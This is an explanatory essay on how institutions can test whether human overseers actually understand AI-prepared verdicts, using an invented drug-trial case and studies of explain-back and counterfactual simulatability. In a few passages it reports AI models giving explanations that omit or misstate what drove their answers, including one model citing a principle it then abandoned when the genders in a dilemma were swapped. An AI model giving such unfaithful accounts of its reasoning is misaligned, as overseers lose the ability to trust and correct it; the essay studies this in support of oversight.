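# Testing Whether an Overseer Understands an AI-Prepared Verdict

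## What separates understanding a verdict from approving it?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means having people monitor, check, correct or override what an AI system does. In one common form, the sign-off, an AI system drafts a judgement on a case, such as whether to license a drug or grant a loan, together with an argument for it, and a person approves or rejects the draft. The judgement and its argument are an AI-prepared verdict, and the person responsible for approving or rejecting it is the overseer.

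Lawmakers and AI developers rely heavily on people to oversee AI systems. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand what the systems can and cannot do. However, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) note in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that the Act does not specify well how much overseers must understand. A signature shows only that the overseer accepted the verdict, for whatever reason. Understanding the verdict means knowing why it follows from the facts of the case, well enough to apply that knowledge to new questions.

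An institution can use four tests to check whether an overseer understands a verdict. In an explain-back, the overseer gives the verdict and its reasons in their own words. In a perturbation, the institution changes one fact of the case and asks what would happen to the verdict. With a planted flaw, it inserts an error and sees whether the overseer finds it. In unaided reconstruction, the overseer rebuilds the argument from the facts without the AI or its text.

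### One trial, two overseers

An invented drug trial shows what the tests have to detect. Researchers randomly assign 120 patients to a drug and 120 to a control treatment. Twenty of the drug patients drop out, and none of them recovers. Of the 100 who finish the course, 60 recover. Nobody drops out of the control group, and 54 of its patients recover. The regulator approves a drug only if it raises the recovery rate by at least 10 percentage points among everyone assigned to it. The AI calculates a recovery rate of 50% for the drug group (60 of 120) and 45% for the control group (54 of 120), a gain of 5 points, and recommends that the regulator reject the drug.

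Counting only the patients who finished gives a misleading result. Of those 100 patients, 60 recovered, and 60% against 45% in the control group is a 15-point gain that would be easy to approve. Random assignment makes the two groups alike at the start, apart from chance, but patients do not drop out at random. Those whom the drug is failing or making ill have the most reason to leave, so excluding dropouts removes failures from the drug group while the control group keeps all of its own.

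Suppose the drug had no effect, so that 54 of 120 patients would recover in either group, and 30 of the drug patients who didn't recover quit because the pills made them sick. The recovery rate among those who finished would be 54 out of 90, or 60%, so a useless drug would show the same 15-point gain over the other group's 45%. The regulator also has to decide whether doctors should offer the drug to patients when no one yet knows who will finish it.

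Two overseers, Marta and Paul, each receive the AI's verdict and enter "reject". Marta has seen that the argument depends on the twenty dropouts and on the denominator of 120. Paul has read a clear and confident text from a system that has usually been right. Their decisions look identical on file, but the difference shows when new information arrives. If the trial's staff trace the dropouts and discover that six of them recovered, Marta can see that the drug group now has 66 recoveries out of 120, or 55%, which is exactly 10 points above the controls, so the drug passes. Paul has to ask the AI again. If the manufacturer complains that the drug beat the control by 15 points among patients who took it properly, Marta can answer, but Paul can't tell which of the two sets of percentages to use.

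### What the file cannot show

In *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (October 2026), Lumbroso distinguishes oversight that requires the supervisor to understand what an AI system did from oversight that requires only a yes or a no, which someone who understands nothing about the output can give. He defines a rubber stamp as approval that would have come regardless of the content. By that definition, a brief approval isn't necessarily a rubber stamp, since a single word can follow real deliberation. Marta's bare "reject" is therefore not a rubber stamp, but Paul's is if he would have entered whatever the AI recommended.

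Lumbroso's real-world case comes from felony sentencing in Virginia, where judges saw a ticked box recommending some nonviolent offenders for alternative punishment. Judges complied with the guidelines whether or not they followed the recommendation, and they did not have to explain their choice. Stevenson and Doleac, in a 2024 study that Lumbroso discusses, estimated that judges gave Black defendants sentences 12 to 24% longer than white defendants with the same risk score. Although a human decided every case, the pattern became visible only in the aggregate because judges did not have to record their reasons. Lumbroso concedes that the study cannot establish whether requiring reasons would have narrowed the gap.

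Organisations can easily count how often overseers disagree with the machine, how long they take, and how often they turn out to be right. Counting disagreements catches the crudest failure. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that build and test software, argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing, and proposes comparing the two rates. A mismatch can expose an overseer who isn't reviewing, but a match doesn't show that he understands the verdicts. Suppose the AI gets 50 of 1,000 verdicts wrong. If Paul endorses them all, his override rate of zero shows that he isn't reviewing. If he learns that zero looks bad and overrides 50 verdicts picked at random, his override rate matches the machine's error rate. On average he will have caught two or three of the 50 errors and overturned 47 or 48 sound verdicts, so his decisions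 are now right about 90% of the time instead of 95%, even though the indicator has improved. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also recommends measuring how many planted faults reviewers catch unaided. Bodkin and colleagues find a similar gap in the figures that AI companies publish about their own research. Of these, the rate at which staff intervene in an AI agent's work comes closest to measuring understanding, but staff may step in because they have understood the code or merely because the output failed.

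Review time can likewise show that an overseer did not understand a verdict, but not that they did. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) relays accounts by Human Rights Watch and others of officers who approved the outputs of AI-assisted targeting systems in as little as twenty seconds, mainly to confirm a demographic characteristic, without examining the system's logic. Nobody could have assessed such a case properly in that time. In the drug trial, however, twenty seconds is plenty for a reviewer who knows how dropouts affect a comparison, and half an hour may not be enough for one who doesn't. Reviewers can also spend a long time on a case without paying attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who face one request after another stop paying close attention to what they approve.

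Correct verdicts are the most deceptive evidence that an overseer understands what he approves, though they look the most solid. An overseer who approves everything is right exactly as often as the AI. If the AI errs once in twenty cases, he scores 95% without checking anything, and he appears more competent as the AI improves. His record also can't reveal when the AI reached the right verdict for a wrong reason.

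Bodkin and colleagues call endorsement without understanding meaningless, which goes a little far. Paul's trust in a reliable system may be reasonable, his name gives the public someone to hold responsible, and he might still stop an obviously absurd draft. But if he approves every verdict, he adds nothing as a check on the AI, because their combined error rate is the same as the AI's alone. Other researchers go further and propose a minimum level of understanding below which oversight becomes empty.

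Oversight also requires more than understanding. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026), a perspective article on hidden hazards in AI systems, uses the phrase "fictional human oversight" for cases where the reviewer lacks time, expertise, evidence, authority or incentives. For example, Marta could pass every test of her understanding and still lack the authority to stop the drug.

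### Understanding as something a person can do

If a tester cannot tell Marta from Paul by the file, the tester needs an account in which understanding has visible consequences. The Oxford philosopher Alison Hills gives one, for moral questions in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) and for understanding in general in a 2016 paper. In her view, understanding why something is so takes more than a correct belief about the reason. A person must also grasp the relationship between the reason and the conclusion. That grasp consists in a set of abilities, including following someone else's explanation, giving it in one's own words, drawing the conclusion from the reasons, and doing the same for a similar but different case.

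Sullivan (2017), in *Understanding*, illustrates the idea with a story adapted from Duncan Pritchard. A house burns down because a box of old 9-volt batteries sparked. The fire marshal explains this to the owner, who knows how such batteries work and now sees that taping over the terminals would have prevented the fire. The owner tells his young daughter that the house burned down because old batteries caught fire. Her belief is true and comes from a good source, but she cannot say how a battery starts a fire or what would have stopped this one. Paul is in much the same position. He may know that the AI recommended rejection "because of the dropouts" without being able to explain or use that reason.

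Three of Hills's abilities correspond to three of the tests. Explain-back requires overseers to give the explanation in their own words. Unaided reconstruction requires them to draw the conclusion from the reasons without the AI's text, so they cannot copy its reasoning. A perturbation gives them a similar but different case, such as one where six dropouts turn out to have recovered. The planted flaw fits less well. It is closest to following an explanation, since a reader who checks that each step supports the next ought to notice when one does not. But Hills's abilities concern good explanations, and a person might follow a sound argument well and still miss a 120 changed to 100. Following is also hard to test directly, because from outside it looks the same as merely agreeing.

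Some philosophers, known as reductionists, deny that understanding is a matter of special abilities and hold that understanding why is simply knowing more facts. Sullivan quotes Paulina Sliwa, who says of a similar fire that the parent understands better than the child because the parent knows more about why the house burned down. Amber Riaz, another reductionist, describes full understanding as a sort of "hyper-knowledge" that also covers neighbouring cases and why the differences between them matter. This is a serious objection for anyone designing tests, because if understanding is a stock of facts, an overseer could acquire it by being told enough of them, and coaching someone through the answers would produce understanding rather than fake it.

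Hills replies that a person can know all the relevant facts and still not see how they connect. Somebody might read in a book that Tibbles is a cat, that Tibbles is a mammal, and that Tibbles is a mammal because she is a cat, and still be unable to work out the third fact from the first. The reductionist can answer that this reader is missing one more fact, that all cats are mammals. Sullivan observes that both camps agree that people who understand have these abilities, but disagree about what the abilities are made of. She thinks they are cognitive abilities, like those involved in ordinary knowledge and unlike a potter's skill with clay. A tester can leave this dispute open and still conclude that some of the questions must be ones whose answers the overseer has not already heard. Paul can learn the answer to the question about six recovered dropouts, but he cannot learn the answers to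 all the questions that somebody might ask about dropouts.

In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* (2017), Sliwa separately argues that the moral version of the account is too narrow, partly because it cannot explain why first-hand experience matters to moral understanding. That objection has less force for a question about denominators than for a verdict about, say, whether a prison treated an inmate cruelly.

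### Three things to understand

An overseer who understands a verdict might understand the case, the AI's argument, or how the AI tends to behave. Someone can understand one of these without the others. A colleague of Marta's who has watched the AI judge fifty trials may correctly predict that it will count everyone assigned to the drug, without knowing why it should. A good statistician may know what the regulator should do about the drug without having read any of the AI's text.

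Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, sorted the measures used in 32 studies of people working with AI predictions. Every measure concerned the right answer to the task, the answer the model would give, or whether the model was wrong. Researchers often measure the second by simulatability, meaning how well a person can predict an AI system's output on a given input. The scheme has no separate place for the AI's argument, which hardly mattered for the prediction tools Chen and colleagues were considering. It does matter when the AI gives a written argument, because the argument can be sound or unsound on its own terms and may not describe what produced the output. Turpin and colleagues, whose 2023 work Lumbroso cites, found that a model's stated reasoning can omit the features that drove its answer.

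Chen and colleagues also show theoretically that, unless we assume people bring some relevant intuition or knowledge to the task, they can learn from explanations how the model decides, but not what the right answer is or when the model is wrong. Paul may learn from the AI's text that the system divides by 120, but he has to judge from what he knows about trials whether 120 is the right number. In their experiments, people agreed with the model more often when the design kept them from using their intuitions. Chen and colleagues caution that these experiments support the theorems only indirectly.

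The four tests reach the three objects unevenly:

| Test | The case | The AI's argument | The AI's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain-back | Only where the overseer goes beyond the text | Yes, mainly this | No |
| Predicting the effect of a perturbation | Yes, if the question is what the verdict should be | Partly | Yes, if the question is what the AI would say |
| Finding a planted flaw | Partly, since some flaws show only against the facts | Yes, mainly this | Very little |
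| Unaided reconstruction | Yes, mainly this | Only where the overseer's route matches the AI's | No |

A tester using the perturbation row could ask either "What should the verdict be if six dropouts recovered?" or "What would the AI say if six dropouts recovered?", and a careless one might not notice the choice. The answers differ only when the AI is wrong, which is when oversight matters. Someone who approves or rejects verdicts mostly needs to understand the case, and Chen and colleagues say the same about doctors, judges and loan officers.

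Lumbroso proposes a test that resembles the perturbation test but examines the written record of a decision. A second reader, who took no part in the work, receives only that record and predicts whether the choice would hold or flip under a stated change. The tester then gives the changed task to the same model, starting fresh, and compares its choice with the prediction. A good score would show that the record contains reasons from which someone can predict the model's choices, but not that Paul had read them. Lumbroso has not yet run the test on any case.

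### Passing and failing by mistake

Any of the four tests can produce a false pass or a false fail. In a false pass, someone passes without the understanding that the tester wants to detect. For example, Paul memorizes "50% against 45%, short of the 10 points required", recites it at the explain-back and satisfies the examiner. A false fail happens when someone has the understanding that oversight needs but fails anyway. Marta may see the point about dropouts at once but explain it so clumsily that the examiner marks her down.

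Sullivan distinguishes two senses of ability, which helps explain why false passes and false fails are both so hard to avoid. In one sense, a person is able to do something simply because she did it, as when a beginner idling at a potter's wheel happens to produce a vase. In the other, she can do it reliably, even when conditions change somewhat. Understanding involves the second sort of ability, but a test shows only a performance. A lucky performance produces a false pass, and when the verdict can only be "approve" or "reject", a guess is right half the time if the two answers are equally common. Bad conditions can produce a false fail. Marta still understands trials at the end of a ten-hour shift, but she may well get the arithmetic wrong.

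A test can also produce a false fail by measuring the wrong thing. Suppose the AI wrongly drops patients from the count whenever their files are incomplete. A tester describes a trial with incomplete files and asks Marta what verdict the AI will give. She works out the correct verdict and answers with that, but the AI gives the opposite one, so the tester marks her wrong. The mark accurately reflects her failure to predict the AI, but it is a false fail if the test is meant to show whether she should be signing off drug trials. A colleague who had merely noticed that the AI drops these patients would have scored higher.

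## What does explaining a verdict back show?

Explain-back is the simplest of the four tests to run, since it needs only an overseer, an examiner and a case, with the AI's text put away. Judging the answer is hard, because a good imitation of an explanation can use most of the same words as a good explanation.

### Scoring an explanation

Before the overseer arrives, a careful examiner works through the case herself and lists the links that a sound argument for the verdict needs. The overseer then explains the verdict without interruption, and the examiner marks each link as present, missing or wrong. She waits until the explanation is finished to ask questions, because asking earlier would give away part of the list. She begins with the links that the overseer skipped or explained only vaguely.

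Suppose Paul explains the drug verdict like this: "The AI ran an intention-to-treat analysis, which is the standard method for randomised trials. On that basis the gain was five points and the threshold is ten, so it's a reject." Everything he says is true. An intention-to-treat analysis counts each patient in their assigned group, whether or not they finished the course.

Marta doesn't use the term. "Twenty people quit the drug and none of them got better," she says. "Without them it's sixty per cent against forty-five, which looks terrific. But people quit because the pills aren't working or make them ill, so you'd be throwing away the drug's failures and keeping the other side's. The rule is about everybody who was put on the drug. Half of them got better, against forty-five per cent. That's a five-point difference, and the drug needed ten."

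| Link in the argument | Paul | Marta |
|---|---|---|
| The 10-point rule covers everyone assigned to the drug | Only inside the technical phrase | Yes |
| The twenty dropouts stay in the count, so the drug's rate is 50% | No | Yes |
| The gain over the controls is 5 points, short of 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Leaving the dropouts out would give 60% against 45% | No | Yes |
| That comparison misleads, because patients quit for reasons tied to how they are doing | No | Yes |

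Paul's phrase implies the rule about everyone assigned, but he gets credit only if he can explain it. So the examiner asks what would have gone wrong if the AI had left the dropouts out. If he can only say that the method wouldn't have been standard, he doesn't have the link. An examiner who listened for correct terminology would have passed him at once, and might have marked Marta down for saying "terrific".

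The examiner's list has to come from the case, not the AI's text. Suppose the AI had wrongly divided by 100 and recommended approval on a 15-point gain. An overseer who faithfully explained that argument would earn full marks against a list copied from the text, and the regulator would approve a drug that fails its approval rule.

### Why not just ask?

Asking overseers whether they understand would be much easier, but people judge their own understanding badly. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes experiments in which the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil had participants rate how well they understood 48 things, such as a zipper or a can opener, on a seven-point scale. Participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them work, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's account. When they rated themselves again, their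 ratings were lower than at the start. They had overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts such as capital cities, the plots of films, or procedures such as cooking pasta.

Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. An argument for a verdict resembles a zipper in that each part has to act on the next, and a person can be familiar with the whole without knowing how the parts connect. The experiments also suggest that explain-back does some good even if nobody marks it, since an overseer who gets stuck explaining a verdict has found a gap in their own understanding.

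One cause of the illusion may be that the question is ambiguous. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that people who ask how a Bluetooth speaker works usually want to know how to pair it with a phone, not how short-range radio operates. People may likewise hear "do you understand this?" as a question about what a thing does, which is easier to answer than how it works. Paul could answer that question, because he knows the verdict stops the drug. *VibeJam* (2026) describes a platform for studying people who build websites with AI agents, and reports a small test that fits this account. Users correctly answered 87.5% of the questions about their own site's features, but only 62.5% of those about which JavaScript functions it contained, where guessing would give 50%.

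AI explanations can produce the same illusion. In a 2021 study, Michael Chromik and colleagues gave people without technical training explanations of individual predictions, which showed how much each factor had pushed the result up or down. Participants used them to draw conclusions about how the model behaved in general, and their sense of understanding shrank once the researchers examined it.

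More recent work shows how easily added text can raise that sense of understanding. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) recruited 128 people online for an experiment with an analysis registered in advance. Participants looked at seven charts, each explaining an AI model's output in a different setting, such as credit risk, heart attacks or faulty circuit boards. They saw every chart once on its own and once with an explanation written by a language model, in one order or the other. Each time, they rated the statement "I understand how the model works" from 1 to 5. The average rating was 3.61 without the added text and 3.96 with it, and average trust in the model's prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. Almost all of the gain in trust was associated with the gain in felt understanding.

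Truss and colleagues did not test whether anyone had understood the charts better. They suggest that the text may have helped, or that a logical-sounding explanation may have made the model seem more credible, and their data fit both explanations. This is a problem for using self-report to check overseers, because a fluent text might raise their ratings whether or not it taught them anything. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that illusions of understanding will grow as outside sources become easier to reach, partly because people may believe they know whatever they could quickly look up or get from an AI.

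### Explain-back in clinics and software projects

Doctors have for years used a form of explain-back called teach-back. A doctor seeking consent to an operation asks the patient to describe in their own words what the surgeon will do and what might go wrong. If the patient leaves something out or gets it wrong, the doctor explains it again and asks again. Clinicians usually blame a poor answer on their own explanation rather than on the patient.

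Teach-back suits consent because it aims to repair the patient's understanding, but it is less suited to deciding whether an overseer may sign. By the last round the patient has heard the right answer at least twice, so a correct reply may only repeat it. Consent also requires less understanding. A patient can consent to an operation knowing that it sometimes causes infections without knowing why, but an overseer who knows that the dropouts count without knowing why is in Paul's position. An institution that borrows teach-back should record the first answer separately from the last.

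Programmers face a problem closer to the overseer's, because AI agents now write code that people have to accept and answer for. LLVM, an open-source project that builds compilers (which turn source code into programs a computer can run), lets contributors use any AI tool, but they must read and review the output before asking anyone else to. They should also be able to answer questions about their work during review, and LLVM strongly recommends that they write the description of a change themselves, including its motivation and any open questions. LLVM says it adopted the policy because its maintainers, the volunteers and staff who review changes, have limited time. Maintainers judge whether a contributor has complied, without a scoring rule, so in practice contributors explain their work back only when a reviewer becomes suspicious enough to ask.

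Other programmers want a firmer check. Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, reviewed 76 sources, most of them articles by working programmers, and found repeated calls for "comprehension gates", which stop code from going ahead until somebody can explain it. One writer wants programmers to explain how their code behaves when all goes well, how it fails, and why they chose this approach. Another describes an AI agent that quizzes developers and blocks the code until they can explain it. A third suggests checking every quarter whether two engineers can explain each file that changes often. Because these are recommendations, the review can't show whether teams with gates understand their code better.

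There is better evidence that the lapses in understanding these gates are meant to catch do occur. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, asked 54 computer science students to build a website for a variant of tic-tac-toe. Some worked with an agent that edited their code directly. Others had a chatbot that offered only short generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Afterwards everyone answered twelve questions about their own code without seeing it, apart from short extracts. Half tested recall, such as which functions the code contained, and half tested reasoning, such as what a given piece was for.

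The students with the agent finished faster and built more accurate sites, but they scored much lower on the questions, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. They could review each edit and read a summary of the agent's work, which is roughly what an overseer gets with an AI-prepared verdict. Those who accepted edits automatically tended to understand less. How well a site worked was a very poor guide to how well the student understood it, and Paul's record of correct verdicts is likewise no guide to how well he understands them.

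The study is limited as evidence about explaining. The questions were multiple choice, nobody had to explain anything aloud, and a person can understand a program but forget what its functions are called. The agent also ran on GPT-4.1, an old model by late 2026. The students with the agent did not do clearly worse on one type of question, about how the site would behave if a piece of code changed. That may be because the researchers showed them the code, so they could work out the answer then.

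Students who use newer AI coding methods report similar trouble. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) followed 18 pairs of students who built applications with agents that wrote both the code and most of the specifications. In a survey of 33 of the students, most said they could not explain the code to a colleague or modify it without the agent. Rozenblit and Keil found that people usually overestimate their own understanding, so these admissions are more believable than claims to understand would be.

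Some students require themselves to understand AI-generated code before they use it. Ahmad (2026), in *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects*, read 621 diary entries by 207 students and found one who rewrote the code and made sure of understanding it first. Another wrote that AI code was fine "as long as I understand the code". Rewriting is the stronger rule because the student can fail at it. The second rule relies on the student's feeling of understanding, which the illusion of explanatory depth inflates.

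### How to pass without understanding

The easiest way to pass without understanding the verdict is to paraphrase. The AI's text already contains reasons that Paul can reword, so that "dropouts were not excluded" becomes "they kept in the people who left". Putting an explanation in one's own words is an achievement for someone who has worked it out, but it is much easier for someone who has just been given it.

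Overseers who take the test every month will also learn what examiners look for, and colleagues will pass it on. If most drug verdicts depend on dropouts, "you have to count everybody" will fit nearly every case, and Paul can add the part about throwing away the failures once he has heard Marta say it. He would then score five out of five, but the examiner couldn't use the score as intended, to tell whether he had learned the argument or only its wording. An AI can also write the answer for him in words that sound like his own.

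The sociologist Harry Collins has studied a more impressive verbal skill, which he calls interactional expertise. People with this skill have learned a field's language by talking with its experts, but they can't do the experts' work. Collins had spent decades among physicists who look for gravitational waves. In a test published in 2006, he and a gravitational-wave physicist each answered questions about the subject, and nine researchers in the field read the answers without knowing who had written which. Seven couldn't tell, and two picked Collins as the physicist. In related tests, judges struggled to identify colour-blind people who answered questions as if they could see colours, presumably because colour-blind people grow up surrounded by talk about colour. The judges much more easily caught people with normal colour vision who pretended to be colour-blind.

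If written answers alone can fail to distinguish a physicist from a sociologist, an explain-back can fail to distinguish someone who can analyse a trial from someone who only talks well about trials. Collins might still be a good overseer. He regards interactional expertise as a real kind of knowledge and argues that people such as managers of large science projects depend on it. Someone who can follow and criticise an argument about dropouts at that level may be able to approve or reject a verdict, even if they could never run a trial. They would be a false pass only if the job also required a practitioner's skill, such as noticing that the dropout figures look wrong. This expertise is also hard to fake, since Collins needed years among physicists to acquire it and Paul won't get it from a page of AI text.

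### How to fail despite understanding

Explain-back can also fail people who understand the verdict. Some explain clumsily, some take the test in their second language, and some freeze when an examiner watches them.

Experienced people can also fail because years of practice have turned their reasoning into a habit, and they no longer go through the steps that the examiner wants to hear. A statistician who has read five hundred trial reports may look first at the number of dropouts, do the division in her head and reject the drug within seconds. If the examiner asks why, she may say only that you always count everybody, which is almost word for word what a coached Paul would say.

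Whether these are really false fails depends on the overseer's job. Hills treats explaining in one's own words as part of understanding. An overseer who must answer a manufacturer's appeal needs to be able to explain a rejection, but one who only has to stop bad verdicts may not.

Examiners can reduce the number of people who fail for reasons unrelated to the job. *Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026) describes an AI system that examined 247 students at an Israeli university on programs they had submitted, with AI help permitted. The students typed their answers, so they could organise and revise an explanation before sending it. The system had instructions not to penalise trivial slips, and it would stop the exam if a student signalled distress, though none did. It also scored understanding separately from whether the student seemed to have written the code, so that nerves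 would not count as evidence of cheating.

### Repairing the test

An examiner can make paraphrase harder by changing the audience. Instead of explaining the verdict to someone who has read the file, Paul might have to explain it to a patient who asks why a drug that worked for 60 people isn't available. The term "intention-to-treat" won't help the patient, so Paul has to find out whether he understands the idea well enough to explain it. The argument for this change is stronger than the evidence for it. It also favours good teachers, so it could fail more overseers who are competent but explain things awkwardly, and an overseer can rehearse a plain-language explanation as easily as a technical one.

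Another way to improve the test is to ask what the explanation leaves open. Marta might answer that the AI's text doesn't show whether the drug helps patients who manage to stay on it, or why the twenty left. To say that, she has to know what the argument doesn't establish, which a paraphrase of the text won't reveal. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues tested this ability with 200 people, who read four kinds of explanation of models that predict disease risk. For each explanation, participants judged one statement that it settled and one that it left open, answering true, false or "cannot infer". With the clearest kind of explanation, 85% answered correctly about what it settled. On the statements left open, only 39% answered correctly even with the best kind of explanation, compared with the 33% expected from guessing.

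Participants who did well on what the explanations settled were not reliably better at spotting what the explanations left open, so the question tests something that an ordinary explain-back misses. Those who wrongly read more into an explanation were also more confident than those who saw its limits, which is another reason not to rely on how sure an overseer sounds. However, four in five participants knew little or nothing about machine learning, so trained overseers might do much better. They might also memorise the answers. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) lists what ten common kinds of explanation leave out, and such a list is easy to learn. The question therefore works best when the answer depends on the particular case.

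The most promising fix is to ask unscripted follow-up questions. Sarne and colleagues' system asked each student three questions about specific lines of their own program, adjusting the difficulty based on the previous answer. Staff removed topics that students could handle using only the assignment instructions. The designers reasoned that a question tests recall if a student can answer it from general theory or from an explanation read shortly before the exam. By the same reasoning, a question about a verdict would be a poor one if the answer is in the AI's text.

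The scores showed no relationship with the quality of the same student's code (a correlation of −0.07, where 0 means none and 1 a perfect match), but rose with the student's average grade across the degree (0.42). The system could have detected understanding that wasn't visible in the code, or good students could simply do well on exams of any kind. Sarne and colleagues have not compared the scores with those of human examiners, so they don't yet know how often the system passes or fails the wrong people.

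Follow-up takes time when people do it. Sarne and colleagues cite a course in which 21 staff spent about 180 hours in total giving 628 students two five-minute oral exams each, or nearly nine minutes per exam. At that rate, examining an overseer on fifty verdicts would take more than seven hours. An institution could instead examine a random sample of verdicts, provided the overseer didn't know in advance which ones it would choose.

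Some follow-up questions separate Marta from Paul better than others. If asked to say more about the dropouts, Paul can paraphrase the AI's text again. It is more revealing to ask him what the verdict should be if six of the dropouts had recovered, because the AI's text has no sentence about that case for him to reword.

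## What does predicting how a verdict would change show?

In a perturbation test, the overseer predicts, without seeing the AI's text, whether changing one fact of the case would change the verdict. Marking this takes less judgement than marking an explain-back, because the tester can work out the right answer beforehand and doesn't have to decide whether a clumsy sentence contains the right idea.

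In the drug trial, the verdict flips if six of the twenty dropouts actually recovered. If only five had, the total would be 65 of 120, or 54.2%, and the regulator would still reject the drug. Anyone who remembers that the dropouts mattered can guess that recoveries among them would help the drug. But an overseer has to know which two rates the argument compares, and how far apart they must be, to work out that five recoveries aren't enough and six are.

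A change to the control group is more likely to expose a misunderstanding. Of the 120 controls, 66 did not recover. Suppose that twelve of those 66 had also dropped out. The verdict stays the same, because those twelve count as failures whether or not they finished, and the control rate is still 54 out of 120. Paul remembers that dropouts in the drug group led to the verdict against the drug, so he may expect dropouts in the control group to reverse it. Someone who wrongly counts only the patients who finished will make the opposite mistake, because the control rate would then rise from 45% to 50% (54 out of 108) and the drug's lead would shrink from 15 points to 10.

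The table gives the right verdict for these changes and two others. Everything else in the trial stays as it was.

| Change to the case | Drug group | Control group | Gain in points | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 of 120 (50%) | 54 of 120 (45%) | 5 | Reject |
| Five dropouts recovered | 65 of 120 (54.2%) | 54 of 120 (45%) | 9.2 | Reject |
| Six dropouts recovered | 66 of 120 (55%) | 54 of 120 (45%) | 10 | Approve |
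| Twelve of the unrecovered controls dropped out | 60 of 120 (50%) | 54 of 120 (45%) | 5 | Reject |
| Six fewer controls recovered | 60 of 120 (50%) | 48 of 120 (40%) | 10 | Approve |
| The rule asks for a gain of only 5 points | 60 of 120 (50%) | 54 of 120 (45%) | 5 | Approve |

### Counterfactual simulatability

Researchers who study AI explanations use a similar but more formal test. They show someone an AI's answer to one question, along with its explanation, and ask what the AI would answer if the question were different. They call the altered question a counterfactual and the measure counterfactual simulatability. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gave the measure the form that most later work builds on. This is a different team from Chen, Feng and colleagues, who sorted the measures in 32 earlier studies.

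One paper opens with the example of an AI that answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would infer that it also answers "yes" for penguins. If it answers "no", it is right about penguins, but its explanation has misled the reader about how it answers.

Chen and colleagues define two measures. *Precision* is the share of predictions that match what the AI actually answers, counting only those altered questions for which the explanation implies some answer:

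precision = matching predictions ÷ altered questions that the explanation lets the reader predict

*Generality* measures how varied those predictable questions are. It is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of them, where similarity might be the share of words two questions have in common.

Suppose a tester writes ten variants of the drug trial, and Paul uses the AI's explanation to predict its verdict on eight of them but answers "can't tell" on the other two. If six of his eight predictions match the AI's actual verdicts, precision is 75%. Generality is low if all eight variants change only the number of dropouts who recovered, and higher if some change the control group or the approval rule. Precision is a poor measure of Paul's understanding because he could raise it by answering "can't tell" whenever a variant looks hard. A test of the overseer should count those answers as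 misses.

Precision also doesn't measure how much the explanation helped, since Paul might have predicted the same answers without it. Other researchers therefore use two phases. In the first, the predictor sees the original question, the AI's answer and the altered question, and predicts the AI's new answer. In the second, the predictor also sees the explanation and predicts again. The uplift is the accuracy in the second phase minus that in the first. If Paul gets six out of ten right without the explanation and eight with it, the uplift is 20 percentage points.

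### What the studies found

Chen and colleagues had crowd workers judge what each explanation implied about the altered questions. To qualify, workers had to answer nine of eleven questions correctly on an entry exam. On yes-or-no questions that took several steps of factual reasoning, GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81 to 84%, which is not high when a coin toss gets 50%. How convincing people found an explanation had a correlation of only about 0.01 with its precision. An overseer who finds the AI's text persuasive has therefore learned little about whether it will help predict the next verdict.

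*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, January 2026) also tested predictions made by people. Twenty-eight volunteers worked on questions that GPT-4 had answered, each with seven altered versions, and were told to predict the AI's answer rather than give their own. They were right 61.4% of the time without the explanation and 63.4% with it, or about 15 more correct predictions in 700. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some participants changed a correct answer because of a plausible detail in the explanation that was irrelevant to the new question.

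Hong and Roth also gave the task to two language models, and the explanations helped the models far more than the volunteers. The weaker model gained about 30 points and the stronger about 15, averaged over the AI systems and question types tested. These averages cover more material than the volunteers saw, so the comparison is rough. But on the questions the volunteers answered, a model's predictions agreed with theirs only about 60% of the time. Chen and colleagues found GPT-4 a reasonable stand-in for people at judging what an explanation implies, but that is a narrower task. A large gain for a model is therefore weak evidence that an overseer would gain as much.

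Most of the newer evidence nevertheless comes from models. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested the explanations of 18 AI systems on 7,000 pairs of cases about matters such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. The second case in each pair was usually another real record that differed from the first in one or two respects. Five language models predicted the AI systems' answers to the second case, and the explanations raised their accuracy by 4 to 11 points. Between 5 and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors were wrong. In one example, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car go straight and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

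*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, June 2026) compared types of explanation, using only models to make the predictions. Three small AI systems answered 1,204 pairs of questions about Wikipedia passages, and another model tried to predict the second answer in each pair from the first. Step-by-step reasoning that a system wrote before answering raised the share of exact matches by 18 to 24 points, while a justification written afterwards raised it by only 3 to 4. Quoting the sentence that had most influenced the answer added 10 to 17 points, but the gain fell to about 2 when a language model rewrote the same kind of evidence in smoother prose. Truss and colleagues found that fluent wording can raise people's sense of understanding, but here it barely improved prediction.

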